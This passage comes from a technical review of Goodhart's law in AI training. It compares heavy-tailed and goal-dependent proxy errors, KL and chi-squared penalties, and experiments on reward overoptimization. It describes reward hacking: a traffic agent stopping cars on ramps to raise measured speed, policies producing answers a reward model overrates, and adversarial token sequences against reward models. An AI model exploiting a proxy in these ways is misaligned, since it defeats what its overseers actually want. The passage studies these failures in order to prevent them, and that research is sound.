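Gui and colleagues tested these predictions in 162 synthetic settings. They combined three distributions of the goal (uniform, normal, and 0 or 1 with equal probability) with six base correlations from 0.5 to 0.95 and nine kinds of error. Eight were independent of the goal: normal, Laplace, and Student-t with 30, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 degrees of freedom. The ninth grew with the size of the goal. For each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 options and measured the goal at values of N up to 512. They counted a downturn only if the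 drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically significant after allowing for the choice of peak.

With a uniform goal, all 24 settings with Student-t errors of 6 or fewer degrees of freedom had a downturn, and none of the other 30 did. The goal kept improving throughout the range with normal errors and plateaued with Laplace errors. Student-t errors with 10 degrees of freedom were borderline, with no significant downturn by the end of the range. Those with 30 degrees of freedom gave results similar to normal errors, although the expected goal must eventually return to the base mean. At N = 512, the factor N^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom, is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

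Downturns were also more common when the goal was 0 or 1 (28 of 54 settings) than when it was normally distributed (17 of 54). A normally distributed goal has no maximum, so some of the extreme scores come from extreme goal values, which can postpone the decline.

Raising the base correlation delayed the downturns and made them smaller, but didn't prevent them. With a uniform goal and 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to N = 32 at 0.95, and the drop by N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the goal. At a correlation of 0.95, raising the degrees of freedom from 2.5 to 6 moved the peak from N = 32 to N = 128 and reduced the drop to 0.02 standard deviations.

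Gui and colleagues conclude that the class of the error's tail determines whether a downturn occurs and the correlation determines when. In their results, however, the tail index shifted the peak at least as much as the correlation did, so it also seems to affect when the downturn occurs.

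## Errors that depend on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy never lowers the expected goal value below its average before selection. But selection can produce options much worse than a random draw if the error depends on the goal, even when every distribution has light tails.

The formula for the expected goal above a cutoff t changes in one respect, because the chance of a large enough error now depends on the goal value v:

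E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) P(X ≥ t − v | V = v) dv / ∫ f(v) P(X ≥ t − v | V = v) dv,

where f is the density of the goal. Good options still need less error to clear the cutoff, but bad options may now receive large errors more often, as when confident wording raises the score of a false answer more than that of a true one. The result of strong selection depends on which effect grows faster as the cutoff rises.

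### Jointly normal goal and error

Suppose that goal and error are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of the goal (not a tail index here), b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the expected goal above a high proxy cutoff m grows like

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m.

The numerator is the covariance between goal and proxy, and the denominator is the variance of the proxy. Their ratio is the slope of the ordinary regression of goal on proxy, so an option with score u has an expected goal value of exactly this slope times u, whether u is low or high.

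Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that positive covariance lowers the expected goal and negative covariance raises it. This is true at a fixed cutoff if the goal varies more than the error, as they assume. But covariance also changes how widely the scores spread, so the same cutoff keeps a different fraction of options. If the fraction is fixed instead, positive covariance can raise the expected goal. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, increasing c from −0.25 to 0 to 0.25 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.8 to 0.71, but raises the expected goal in the top 1% from 2.31 to 2.38 to 2.52.

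If a + c is negative, the slope is negative, and stronger selection lowers the expected goal without limit. The assumption that a exceeds b also rules out this case, because a covariance can't be larger in size than √(ab), so c can fall below −a only if b is greater than a. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of goal lowers the expected error by 1.5 units and so lowers the expected proxy by half a unit. The expected goal is −0.94 in the top 1% and −1.75 in the top millionth, even though goal, error and proxy are all normally distributed.

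Such a proxy is easy to detect. Since a + c is the covariance between goal and proxy in the base distribution, the two are negatively correlated before any selection, and a modest sample of carefully evaluated options would show this correlation. A proxy that helps at first and does harm later can't be jointly normal with the goal and requires a different kind of dependence.

### Normal errors with unequal variance

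The error may often average zero at every goal value but vary more at some values than at others. Gui and colleagues analysed normally distributed errors of this kind for a bounded goal, assuming that the error's standard deviation σ(v) changes continuously with the goal value v and is largest at a single value. As the proxy score goes to infinity, the expected goal value then converges to the value where σ(v) is largest, whether that is the best possible value, the worst or somewhere between.

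The reason is visible in the logarithm of the density of a score s at goal value v. Apart from terms that don't grow with s, it is

−s² / (2σ(v)²) + s·v / σ(v)².

The advantage of a larger variance is in the first term, which grows in proportion to s², while the advantage of a higher goal value is in the second, which grows in proportion to s. A larger variance therefore eventually outweighs any difference in goal value, but only at very high scores if the variances are nearly equal.

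One example is a proxy that is wrong by a random percentage, U = V(1 + ε), where V is the goal value and ε is normal. The standard deviation of the error is proportional to the absolute value of V. If the worst option's V is further from zero than the best option's, strong selection on U converges on the worst option.

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N in 12 settings, with the goal distributed uniformly with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the six settings where the noise increased with the goal, the expected goal was highest at N = 512, the largest N tested. Four of the six settings where the noise decreased with the goal showed a statistically significant downturn by then. The largest drop from the peak was 1.94 standard deviations of the goal, which left the result worse than a random draw. In one of the settings with a downturn, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs of options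 correctly. The same mechanism can affect answers that are simply right or wrong, if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers.

A related counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that an unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe. The goal is standard normal. If it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise the error is zero. Outside that range the proxy equals the goal, so an option scores above a high cutoff t only if its goal value is above t, which has a probability of order e^(−t²/2). Options inside the range score above t with a probability of order e^(−t²/8), which is far larger. Nearly all the top-scoring options therefore have goal values below 1.

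The expected goal converges to 1, although Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to its base mean of 0. All goal values in the band share the same error variance, so the s² term is the same for each and only the s·v term distinguishes between them. Selection multiplies the density of goal value v by roughly e^(tv/4), which increasingly favours the top of the band. Convergence is slow and uneven. The expected goal is 0.74 for the top third of options, falls to 0.32 for the top 2% and rises to 0.57 for about one option in 2 million. The example still refutes the general claim, because the expected goal stays bounded even though the goal has no maximum.

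If the error had variance 4 at every goal value, the expected goal would grow without limit. Removing the errors from the best options therefore makes the proxy worse under strong selection. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that preceded the paper, Thomas and Kwa (2023) take this as a sign that success with light-tailed errors is fragile. When the goal has a lighter tail than the error, success requires the proxy to overrate good options as much as bad ones.

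The proxy becomes harmful if we move the noisy band so that only options with goal values between −2 and −1 have errors, again normal with variance 4. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 0.80 in the base distribution, and the proxy is unbiased at every goal value. The expected goal is 1.6 in the top 3% by proxy value, 0.4 in the top 0.3% and −1.3 in the top 0.01%, and it tends to −1 in the limit. Someone who tested this proxy by keeping the top 3% would see a large improvement and no sign of the loss under stronger selection.

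### Heavy tails that depend on the goal

With power-law errors, the tail can be heavier for some goal values than for others. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied an example in which bad options receive the largest errors. The goal is exponential with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. Given a goal value v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v · ((x/η)^κ − 1)) for x ≥ η,

where η is the smallest possible error. Options with v close to zero often have enormous errors, while those with large v rarely have errors much above η. Averaged over all options, the error follows a power law with tail index κ.

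Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the expected goal above a high cutoff m is approximately (η/m)^κ, which goes to zero as m rises. If the error had the same power-law distribution but were independent of the goal, the expected goal would return to 1. They emphasize that a larger κ (a lighter tail) makes the expected goal fall faster.

This conclusion also depends on comparing proxies at the same cutoff. The fraction α of options that clear a high cutoff is about (η/m)^κ, so in the limit the expected goal at a given strength of selection is approximately α, whatever the tail index. At cutoffs too low for this approximation to hold, a lighter tail is much better, as the table shows for η = 1.

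| Selected fraction α | Expected goal, error tail index 2 | Expected goal, error tail index 4 | Expected goal with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 5.18 | 5.61 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.35 | 7.91 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.0001 | 4.15 | 10.21 |
| Top millionth | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 14.82 |

With a tail index of 4, options with high goal values make up most of the selected group until α falls below about 0.01%. Even at a fixed cutoff, the expected goal is lower for tail index 4 than for tail index 2 only when the cutoff is above about 23. At cutoffs that high, fewer than one option in 250,000 is selected when the tail index is 4.

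This is strong Goodhart's law in Majka and El-Mhamdi's sense. With tail index 4, it also meets El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier, different definition, because the correlation between proxy and goal falls from 0.88 in the base distribution to −0.40 in the limit. The correlation stays negative because the largest errors always belong to the worst of the remaining options. With a bounded goal and independent power-law errors, it returns to zero instead.

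The goal in this example can't fall below zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a proxy for which the expected goal goes to minus infinity. Their goal is never positive, and its negative is exponential with mean 1. At every goal value the error has mean zero and the same variance ε², so neither bias nor unequal variance can explain the failure. Half the time the error is a fixed negative number, and half the time it comes from a power law with tail index

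3 + 1/(1 − v).

The tail index is 4 for the best options, where v = 0, and approaches 3 as v goes to minus infinity, so the error has heavier tails for worse options. Because the error is unbiased at every goal value, the base correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), the same as for an independent error. A small enough ε brings it as close to 1 as desired.

At a high cutoff m, very bad options are more likely to have a huge error, but they are also rare. Together, these effects put the typical selected option's goal value near −(√(ln m) − 1), where m is measured in units of the smallest power-law error. This value falls to minus infinity extremely slowly. When selection keeps about one option in 10²⁰, the expected goal value is between −3 and −4, compared with a base mean of −1. Reaching −10 would require a selected fraction below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The theorem therefore shows that correlation, unbiasedness and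 constant variance together can't rule out unlimited harm, although this proxy would never cause it in practice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude more generally that overoptimization favours the goal values at which the error's tail is thickest. This can do serious damage much sooner than in their example if the tails differ more sharply or the worst options are more common.

### Is dependence the likelier cause of failure?

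Several readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a proxy is more likely to fail because its error depends on the goal than because an independent error has a heavy tail. One argued that people choose a proxy because it works in familiar conditions, and that elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or opposed to it. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than people. Similarly, an expert's rating of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhuman psychological manipulation.

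Thomas and Kwa largely accept this. They consider extremal Goodhart, where the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, more important overall. They studied independent errors because they wanted to understand the regressional variant, and because earlier work had already shown that optimizing for one objective can damage another. They found it more interesting that optimization could fail even without such a conflict. To show the goal falling to minus infinity, they would have had to assume some dependence between the error and the goal, and they couldn't think of a simple assumption that would work.

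They also defend independence as a rough approximation for some errors. An answer might get an extreme score because it is very persuasive or because it tricks the rater into typing a huge number. They argue that a feature that causes such a large error probably exists for that purpose and needn't have an equally large effect on the answer's real value.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the independence assumption, but it doesn't provide an alternative prediction. If the error can depend on the goal in any way, the expected goal can rise, level off or fall in any pattern. Kwa and colleagues themselves suggest dependence as an explanation for losses that other researchers measured with reward models. Testing that explanation requires specifying how the error depends on the goal.

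The rule for normal errors with unequal variance is one such simple specification. An evaluator can group options by true quality and compare how widely the proxy scores vary within each group. If the scores of poor options vary most, strong selection on the proxy is risky. This test uses ordinary samples, so it can miss a difference that appears only among extreme errors, like the one in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction.

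A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a plausible mistake can create an error that depends on the goal. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown them. The proxy gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past recommendations, but the goal gives it only as much as 5, so the proxy underestimates how easily the algorithm changes the user's tastes. Across 100,000 sampled versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The highest goal value was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a goal value of 986, less than 2% as much.

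In this simulation, the algorithm's settings determine both the proxy and the goal, so the error isn't noise. The error's distribution also looks heavy-tailed, so the result doesn't separate the effect of dependence on the goal from the effect of the tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the result as suggestive, not compelling, evidence about real systems.

### Failures that need no tails

Optimizing a proxy can also damage the goal when the proxy has no random error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a goal that depends on several features and a proxy that includes only some of them. Improving any feature uses limited resources, so an optimizer can raise the proxy by taking resources from the omitted features.

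Suppose a school has three hours a day to divide among reading, mathematics and music. Each subject is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, and the goal is the sum of these values. The proxy is a test that covers only reading and mathematics. At first the school spends half an hour on each subject and wastes the rest of the time, which gives a goal value of 2.12. Splitting the wasted time evenly between the tested subjects raises the goal to 2.94. After that, the test score can rise further only by taking time from music, and cutting music entirely lowers the goal to 2.45. If each subject were worth the logarithm of its hours instead, the goal would fall without limit as the time for music approached zero.

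In this example, the error is the negative of music's value. Under the square-root rule, the error can't exceed zero, so it has no upper tail. It is largest when the school neglects music. The turning point depends on how much time the school was wasting, and a distribution of errors over random timetables would describe the turning point only indirectly.

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* criticizes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for assuming that every improvement makes something else worse, which excludes changes such as using the school's wasted time. The assumption is reasonable once an optimizer has found all the improvements that make nothing worse, but it is little help in understanding the earlier stage, when proxy and goal can improve together. The reader also notes that in the model, the outcome is fairly good if optimization is gradual enough for people to keep changing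 which features the proxy includes.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. With finitely many states and actions, the possible descriptions form a convex shape with flat faces, and the expected reward is a linear function on that shape. The true and proxy rewards each have a direction in which they increase fastest.

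For example, the shape could be a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with x as the proxy and x + 2y as the goal. An optimizer starting at (0.5, 1) moves right, and the goal rises from 2.5 to 3 by the time the optimizer reaches the slanted edge at (1, 1). To increase x further, the optimizer has to move down that edge to (2, 0), where the goal is 2, lower than at the start.

The same thing can happen in higher dimensions. If the angle between the proxy and goal directions is less than 90 degrees, the first movement from inside the shape always improves the goal. Each time the optimizer reaches a new face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the goal. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly after every turn. They use this to explain why stronger optimization makes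 losses more likely. Losses are less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

They measured how often losses occur in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and created a series of proxies by gradually blending in the other. Performance on the goal fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This rate depends on how they chose the environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. All the rewards were bounded and the environments finite, so these losses didn't require heavy-tailed errors.

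## KL penalties and heavy-tailed error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the base model. The reward model is trained on answers similar to the base model's, so its errors are probably smallest near the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the effect of those errors. The penalty also helps stabilize training and keep text fluent, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025).

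*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two 2025 projects that omitted the KL penalty when training models to reason. It also argues that the penalty limits how far a model moves towards a wrong objective but doesn't correct the objective. If the proxy has a heavy tail, the penalty doesn't limit how high the proxy score can go.

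### Why the optimum is an exponential tilt

The penalized objective is E[U] − β · KL, and its solution multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(U/β). To see why, let π₀ be the base distribution and Z the average of e^(U/β) under it. Define the tilted distribution

π\* = π₀ · e^(U/β) / Z.

Rearranging gives U = β ln(π\*/π₀) + β ln Z. For any candidate distribution π, average this expression over π and subtract the penalty, which is β times the average of ln(π/π₀). The base probabilities cancel, leaving

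E[U] − β · KL(π, π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

The last divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. This argument requires Z to be finite. If U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum, but the formula doesn't show what policies with very high objective values look like.

### A large proxy score at almost no cost

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that such policies exist. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as large as desired and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as desired.

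The proof constructs a new distribution using a constant c and a cutoff t larger than c. It raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same, and scales down the probabilities of all other scores so that the total stays 1. Scores above t then contribute more than t · c/t = c to the new mean, however large t is. When t is large, the rest of the distribution hardly changes, so its contribution stays close to the original mean.

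The probability ratio is constant on each side of the cutoff. With p = P(U > t), the divergence is therefore

KL = (c/t) · ln((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) · ln((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)).

The second term goes to zero as t grows, and the first is at most (c/t) · ln(1/p). For a heavy-tailed score and any rate s > 0, there are arbitrarily large cutoffs t at which p exceeds e^(−st). At those cutoffs, ln(1/p) is below st, so the first term is below cs. Because we can choose s as small as we like, we can make the divergence as small as we like.

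Suppose P(U > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, which gives a base mean of 1.5, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the base probability of a higher score is one in a billion, and the construction raises it to 1%. The divergence is

0.01 · ln(10⁷) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

That is less than a tenth of the KL divergence of best-of-16, yet the mean score rises to 16.5 because scores above t average 1.5t. At t = 1,000,000, the construction gives scores above t a probability of one in 100,000, which keeps the mean at 16.5 but reduces the divergence to about 0.0003 nats.

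The mean can also grow while the divergence shrinks. If the construction raises the probability of scores above t to t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, then at t = 10 billion the mean is about 150 and the divergence is about 0.0000005 nats.

With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), so ln(1/p) = t and the first term is c + (c/t) · ln(c/t), which approaches c as t grows. For c = 10, the divergence is 9.94 nats at t = 1,000 and almost exactly 10 at t = 1,000,000, so raising the cutoff does not reduce it. For a standard normal score with the same c, the divergence rises with t and is about 5,000 nats at t = 1,000.

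### From score distributions to language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than choosing a score directly, and training penalizes changes in its token probabilities. Kwa and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that the construction still works in this setting.

We can construct a new distribution of complete answers by multiplying the probability of every answer that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other answer by another. Answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions of answers equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. A model can generate answers from the new distribution by picking each token with the probability that an answer from that distribution would continue that way, given the text so far. The product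 of these token probabilities is the new probability of the whole answer. The divergence for the whole answer equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it remains as small as before.

The proof relies on the fact that, in text generation, choosing a token always appends it and the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose environment responds at random, because the agent can't freely set the probability of each outcome.

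### What happens to the goal

A small divergence limits how much a light-tailed goal can improve. Applying the identity for the penalized objective to V, with 1/s in place of β, gives

E[V] under the new policy ≤ (KL + ln E₀[e^(sV)]) / s

for any s > 0, where E₀ is the average under the base distribution. For a standard normal goal, ln E₀[e^(sV)] is s²/2, and the best choice of s gives a limit of √(2 · KL). In the example with c = 10, the expected goal can therefore rise by at most 0.55 standard deviations at t = 1,000 and 0.024 at t = 1,000,000, even though the mean proxy score is 16.5 in both cases.

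When the goal is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy scores but expected goal values no higher than the base policy's. This is the KL version of catastrophic Goodhart. Unlike the results for threshold selection, it doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

Kwa and colleagues go further in Theorem 2, stating that the mean of a light-tailed variable returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. This requires both the lower and upper tails to be light. If extremely bad answers follow a power law, the same construction applied to −V produces a policy with almost no divergence and a very large loss. When goal and error are both heavy-tailed, a small divergence restricts neither. In a discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an essay version of the argument, its author gives the example of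 infinite utility combined with an error of minus infinity.

### Light tails: the goal is tilted by itself

If goal and error are independent and the optimum exists, the tilt splits into two factors:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

The base distribution is also a product of separate distributions for V and X, so V and X remain independent after tilting. The distribution of the goal V is tilted by e^(V/β), exactly as if the proxy had no error. For any level c, tilting reduces the odds of a goal value below c against one above c + 1 by a factor of at least e^(1/β), which grows as β falls. If optima exist for arbitrarily small β and the goal has no upper bound, its expected value therefore grows without limit as β approaches zero.

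This conclusion is Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, but their published proof is circular. It splits the new distribution at its median score and, in the last step, assumes that the expected goal is infinite, which is what it was meant to prove. The factorization avoids this circularity and doesn't need their assumption that U has a continuous distribution.

Tilting the distribution of the error X still uses up divergence without improving the goal. If the error and the goal are independent, their divergences add up to the total. With a standard normal goal, a normal error and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal before optimization, 81% of the total divergence comes from shifting the goal. At 10 nats, the expected goal is 4.02 standard deviations above its original mean, compared with 4.47 for a perfect proxy.

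Exponential tails are the boundary case. If the error X has an exponential tail with rate μ, the average of e^(X/β) is finite only when β is above 1/μ. The construction from Theorem 1 moves probability c/t above a distant cutoff t, which raises the mean score by at least about c and the KL divergence by about cμ nats. The objective therefore increases by about c(1 − βμ). This is positive when β is below 1/μ, and c can be as large as desired.

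The table compares a normal error with a Laplace error for a standard normal goal and a base correlation of 0.9. The Laplace error has exponential tails with scale b = 0.342.

| Penalty β | Expected goal | Expected error, normal | Expected error, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.35 | 2.86 | 0.67 | 15.7 |
| 0.343 | 2.92 | 0.68 | 220 |

For β above 0.342, the expected goal is the same with normal and Laplace errors, but the expected Laplace error goes to infinity as β falls toward 0.342. Below that value, there is no optimum with Laplace errors, while with normal errors the expected goal keeps rising, reaching 4 at β = 0.25. If the divergence is fixed instead of β, an optimum still exists with Laplace errors. Its expected goal levels off at 2.92 as the allowed divergence grows, the same plateau as under threshold selection.

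Theorem 4 assumes only that goal and error are light-tailed, and the paper's definition of light-tailed includes exponential tails. With exponential tails, no optimum exists once β is small enough, but the theorem takes the limit as β goes to zero. Requiring both tails to fall faster than every exponential is enough to fix this.

### Limits of the negative result

The heavy-tailed result shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. At t = 1,000 in the example, only one base answer in a billion scores above the cutoff, so an optimizer that learns from sampled answers would probably never sample one unless it could approach them gradually. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the true objective could also improve.

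They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Their toy model has three adjustable quantities: the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of faulty answers that the proxy overrates, and how much it overrates them. Once the overrating is extreme, lowering the quality of ordinary answers reduces the proxy score only slightly and leaves more of the fixed divergence for producing faulty answers.

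In a bounded version of this model, faulty answers have a base probability of one in a billion, a proxy score of 1,000 and a goal value equal to the base mean. The goal values of all other answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy measures them perfectly. If the trainer allows 5 nats of KL divergence, the policy that maximizes the expected proxy score gives faulty answers 27% of the time, and the goal value of its other answers averages only 0.02 standard deviations above the base mean. Without the faulty answers, 5 nats would have raised the average goal value by 3.16 standard deviations.

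Real reward models have a highest possible score, so an optimum exists for every β, but this example shows that the optimum can still be bad. Fewer than 2% of answers are faulty at β = 60, but almost 99% are at β = 40. The outcome depends heavily on the maximum score. If the same faulty answers scored only 10, they wouldn't make up half of all answers until β fell to about 0.43, and by then the other answers would average 2.3 standard deviations above the base mean.

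The faulty answers would be harder to notice if they were rare. The essay warned that a policy could be impossible to recognize from its behaviour if it differed from the base model on only a tiny fraction of answers. A reader objected that training would have to sample such answers for the policy to learn them, and that their enormous rewards would make them easy to catch. The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods whose intermediate steps people can't inspect.

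Clipping the reward, so that every score above a maximum B counts as B, prevents unlimited proxy growth. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy then spreads its probability over all answers that score at least B, in their base proportions, which is the same as threshold selection at B. In the earlier example of correct and incorrect answers with Student-t errors, clipping at the score reached by the top 20% would leave 85% of answers correct in this limit.

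The essay also proposes capping the probability ratio. The best policy under a cap of 1/α is threshold selection that keeps the top fraction α, so a cap also limits selection to a chosen strength.

Clipping is harmless when large rewards carry no extra information about the goal. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that profits from stock trading are themselves heavy-tailed. An agent with clipped profits would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, so clipping would add a new error to the proxy.

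### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Let L be the ratio of an option's new probability to its base probability. Then

χ² = E₀[(L − 1)²].

KL is the average of log L over the new distribution, whereas χ² is the average of L itself, minus 1. For an answer that becomes ten million times as likely, log L is about 16 and L is ten million. In the example for Theorem 1, moving the cutoff from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises χ² from about 100,000 to about 100 million. (χ² here is unrelated to the tail dependence coefficient χ.)

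The chi-squared divergence also gives a lower bound on the goal. Measure goal and proxy in standard deviations from their base means, call them v and u, and let ρ be their base correlation. Then

v = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) · w,

where w has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with u. After optimization, the average of w is E₀[Lw], which equals E₀[(L − 1)w] because w averages zero in the base distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this average to the square root of E₀[(L − 1)²] · E₀[w²], which is √χ². In the worst case w falls by that amount, so

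gain in v ≥ ρ · (gain in u) − √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

The derivation requires only that the variances are finite and that every action the new policy takes is one the base policy could take. The errors don't have to be normal or independent of the goal.

For threshold selection, L is 1/α for the selected options and 0 for the rest, so χ² = 1/α − 1. For the top 1%, χ² is 99. If the proxy is normal, the average score in that group is 2.67, so a base correlation of 0.9 guarantees a gain of only 2.40 − 4.34 = −1.94. The table compares the guarantee with the actual gain when goal and proxy are jointly normal.

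| Selected fraction α | Guaranteed gain, ρ = 0.9 | Actual gain, ρ = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, ρ = 0.99 | Actual gain, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.27 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | −1.94 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Top 0.1% | −10.75 | 3.03 | −1.13 | 3.33 |

Even with a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee fails before selection reaches the top 0.1%, because a small group at the top can have very poor goal values when the correlation across all options is high.

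The version in *Correlated Proxies* has the form (gain in u − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ, which gives −1.86 and 1.27 for the top 1%. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) improves on both forms by replacing χ² with χ² minus the squared proxy gain. This works because the part of L − 1 that is proportional to u can't affect the average of w. The new bound gives −1.78 and 1.29. Some goal with the given correlation attains it, so no better bound is possible from these quantities, and the wide gap at ρ = 0.9 is not due to loose mathematics.

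A positive bound proves that the goal improved, but the goal may also have improved when the bound is negative. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed environments in which some policy improves both proxy and goal but no policy makes their bound positive.

The same inequality also limits the proxy's gain to √χ² standard deviations, which rules out the construction in Theorem 1 if the score has finite variance. With a tail index below 2, the variance is infinite and the bound no longer applies. If P(U > t) = t^(−1.5), raising the probability of scores above t to c/t gives a chi-squared divergence of about c²/√t, which again goes to zero as t grows.

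Even with finite variance, it isn't safe to keep relaxing the limit on χ². Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the optimal policy for a family of penalties that includes this limit. Under a χ² limit, that policy gives no weight to answers that score below some cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. This is the same as mixing policies that each select only answers above a threshold, with thresholds at the cutoff and all higher values. As the limit keeps rising, the cutoff goes to infinity. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal then falls back to its base mean.

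### Experiments with other penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in four simulated environments and in language model training, where a larger reward model served as the goal. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes. The two agree when people drive normally. Without a penalty, the optimizer learned to stop its cars on the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

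Training from human feedback usually penalizes changes in the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in occupancy, meaning how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, because small changes in actions can eventually lead to very different states. Their simulated insulin controller gave only slightly less insulin at each step, yet patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They proved that a penalty on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing occupancy.

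The table gives the median goal value over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better, and units differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
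| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty avoided the collapse that occurred without one. The evidence for comparing occupancy instead of actions is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared instead of KL. In the glucose environment, switching from actions to occupancy made a large difference, and switching from KL to chi-squared made a small one. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, while the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. In the pandemic environment, KL did better than chi-squared when the penalty compared only states (−10.24 against −10.68).

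Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best strength this way requires measuring the goal, which people often can't do. They also found that the network Laidlaw and colleagues used to estimate probability ratios was undertrained, so some policies still reached states that the base policy never visits. Training it longer made these visits much rarer in several environments.

Zhang and colleagues varied the tail of the proxy, which none of these experiments did. They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which makes the tail much heavier but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed rewards and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Under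 Rényi penalties, a family whose order-2 member is ln(1 + χ²), the score typically rose and then levelled off.

They observed the same contrast when a policy attacked a reward model with token sequences that need not form meaningful text, so the heavy tail came from the reward model's faults. Both experiments used the same coefficient, β = 1, for every penalty. A Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the penalty was stronger in the Rényi runs for the same change in policy. Some of their stability may have come from staying closer to the base model.

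## Are reward-model scores heavy-tailed?

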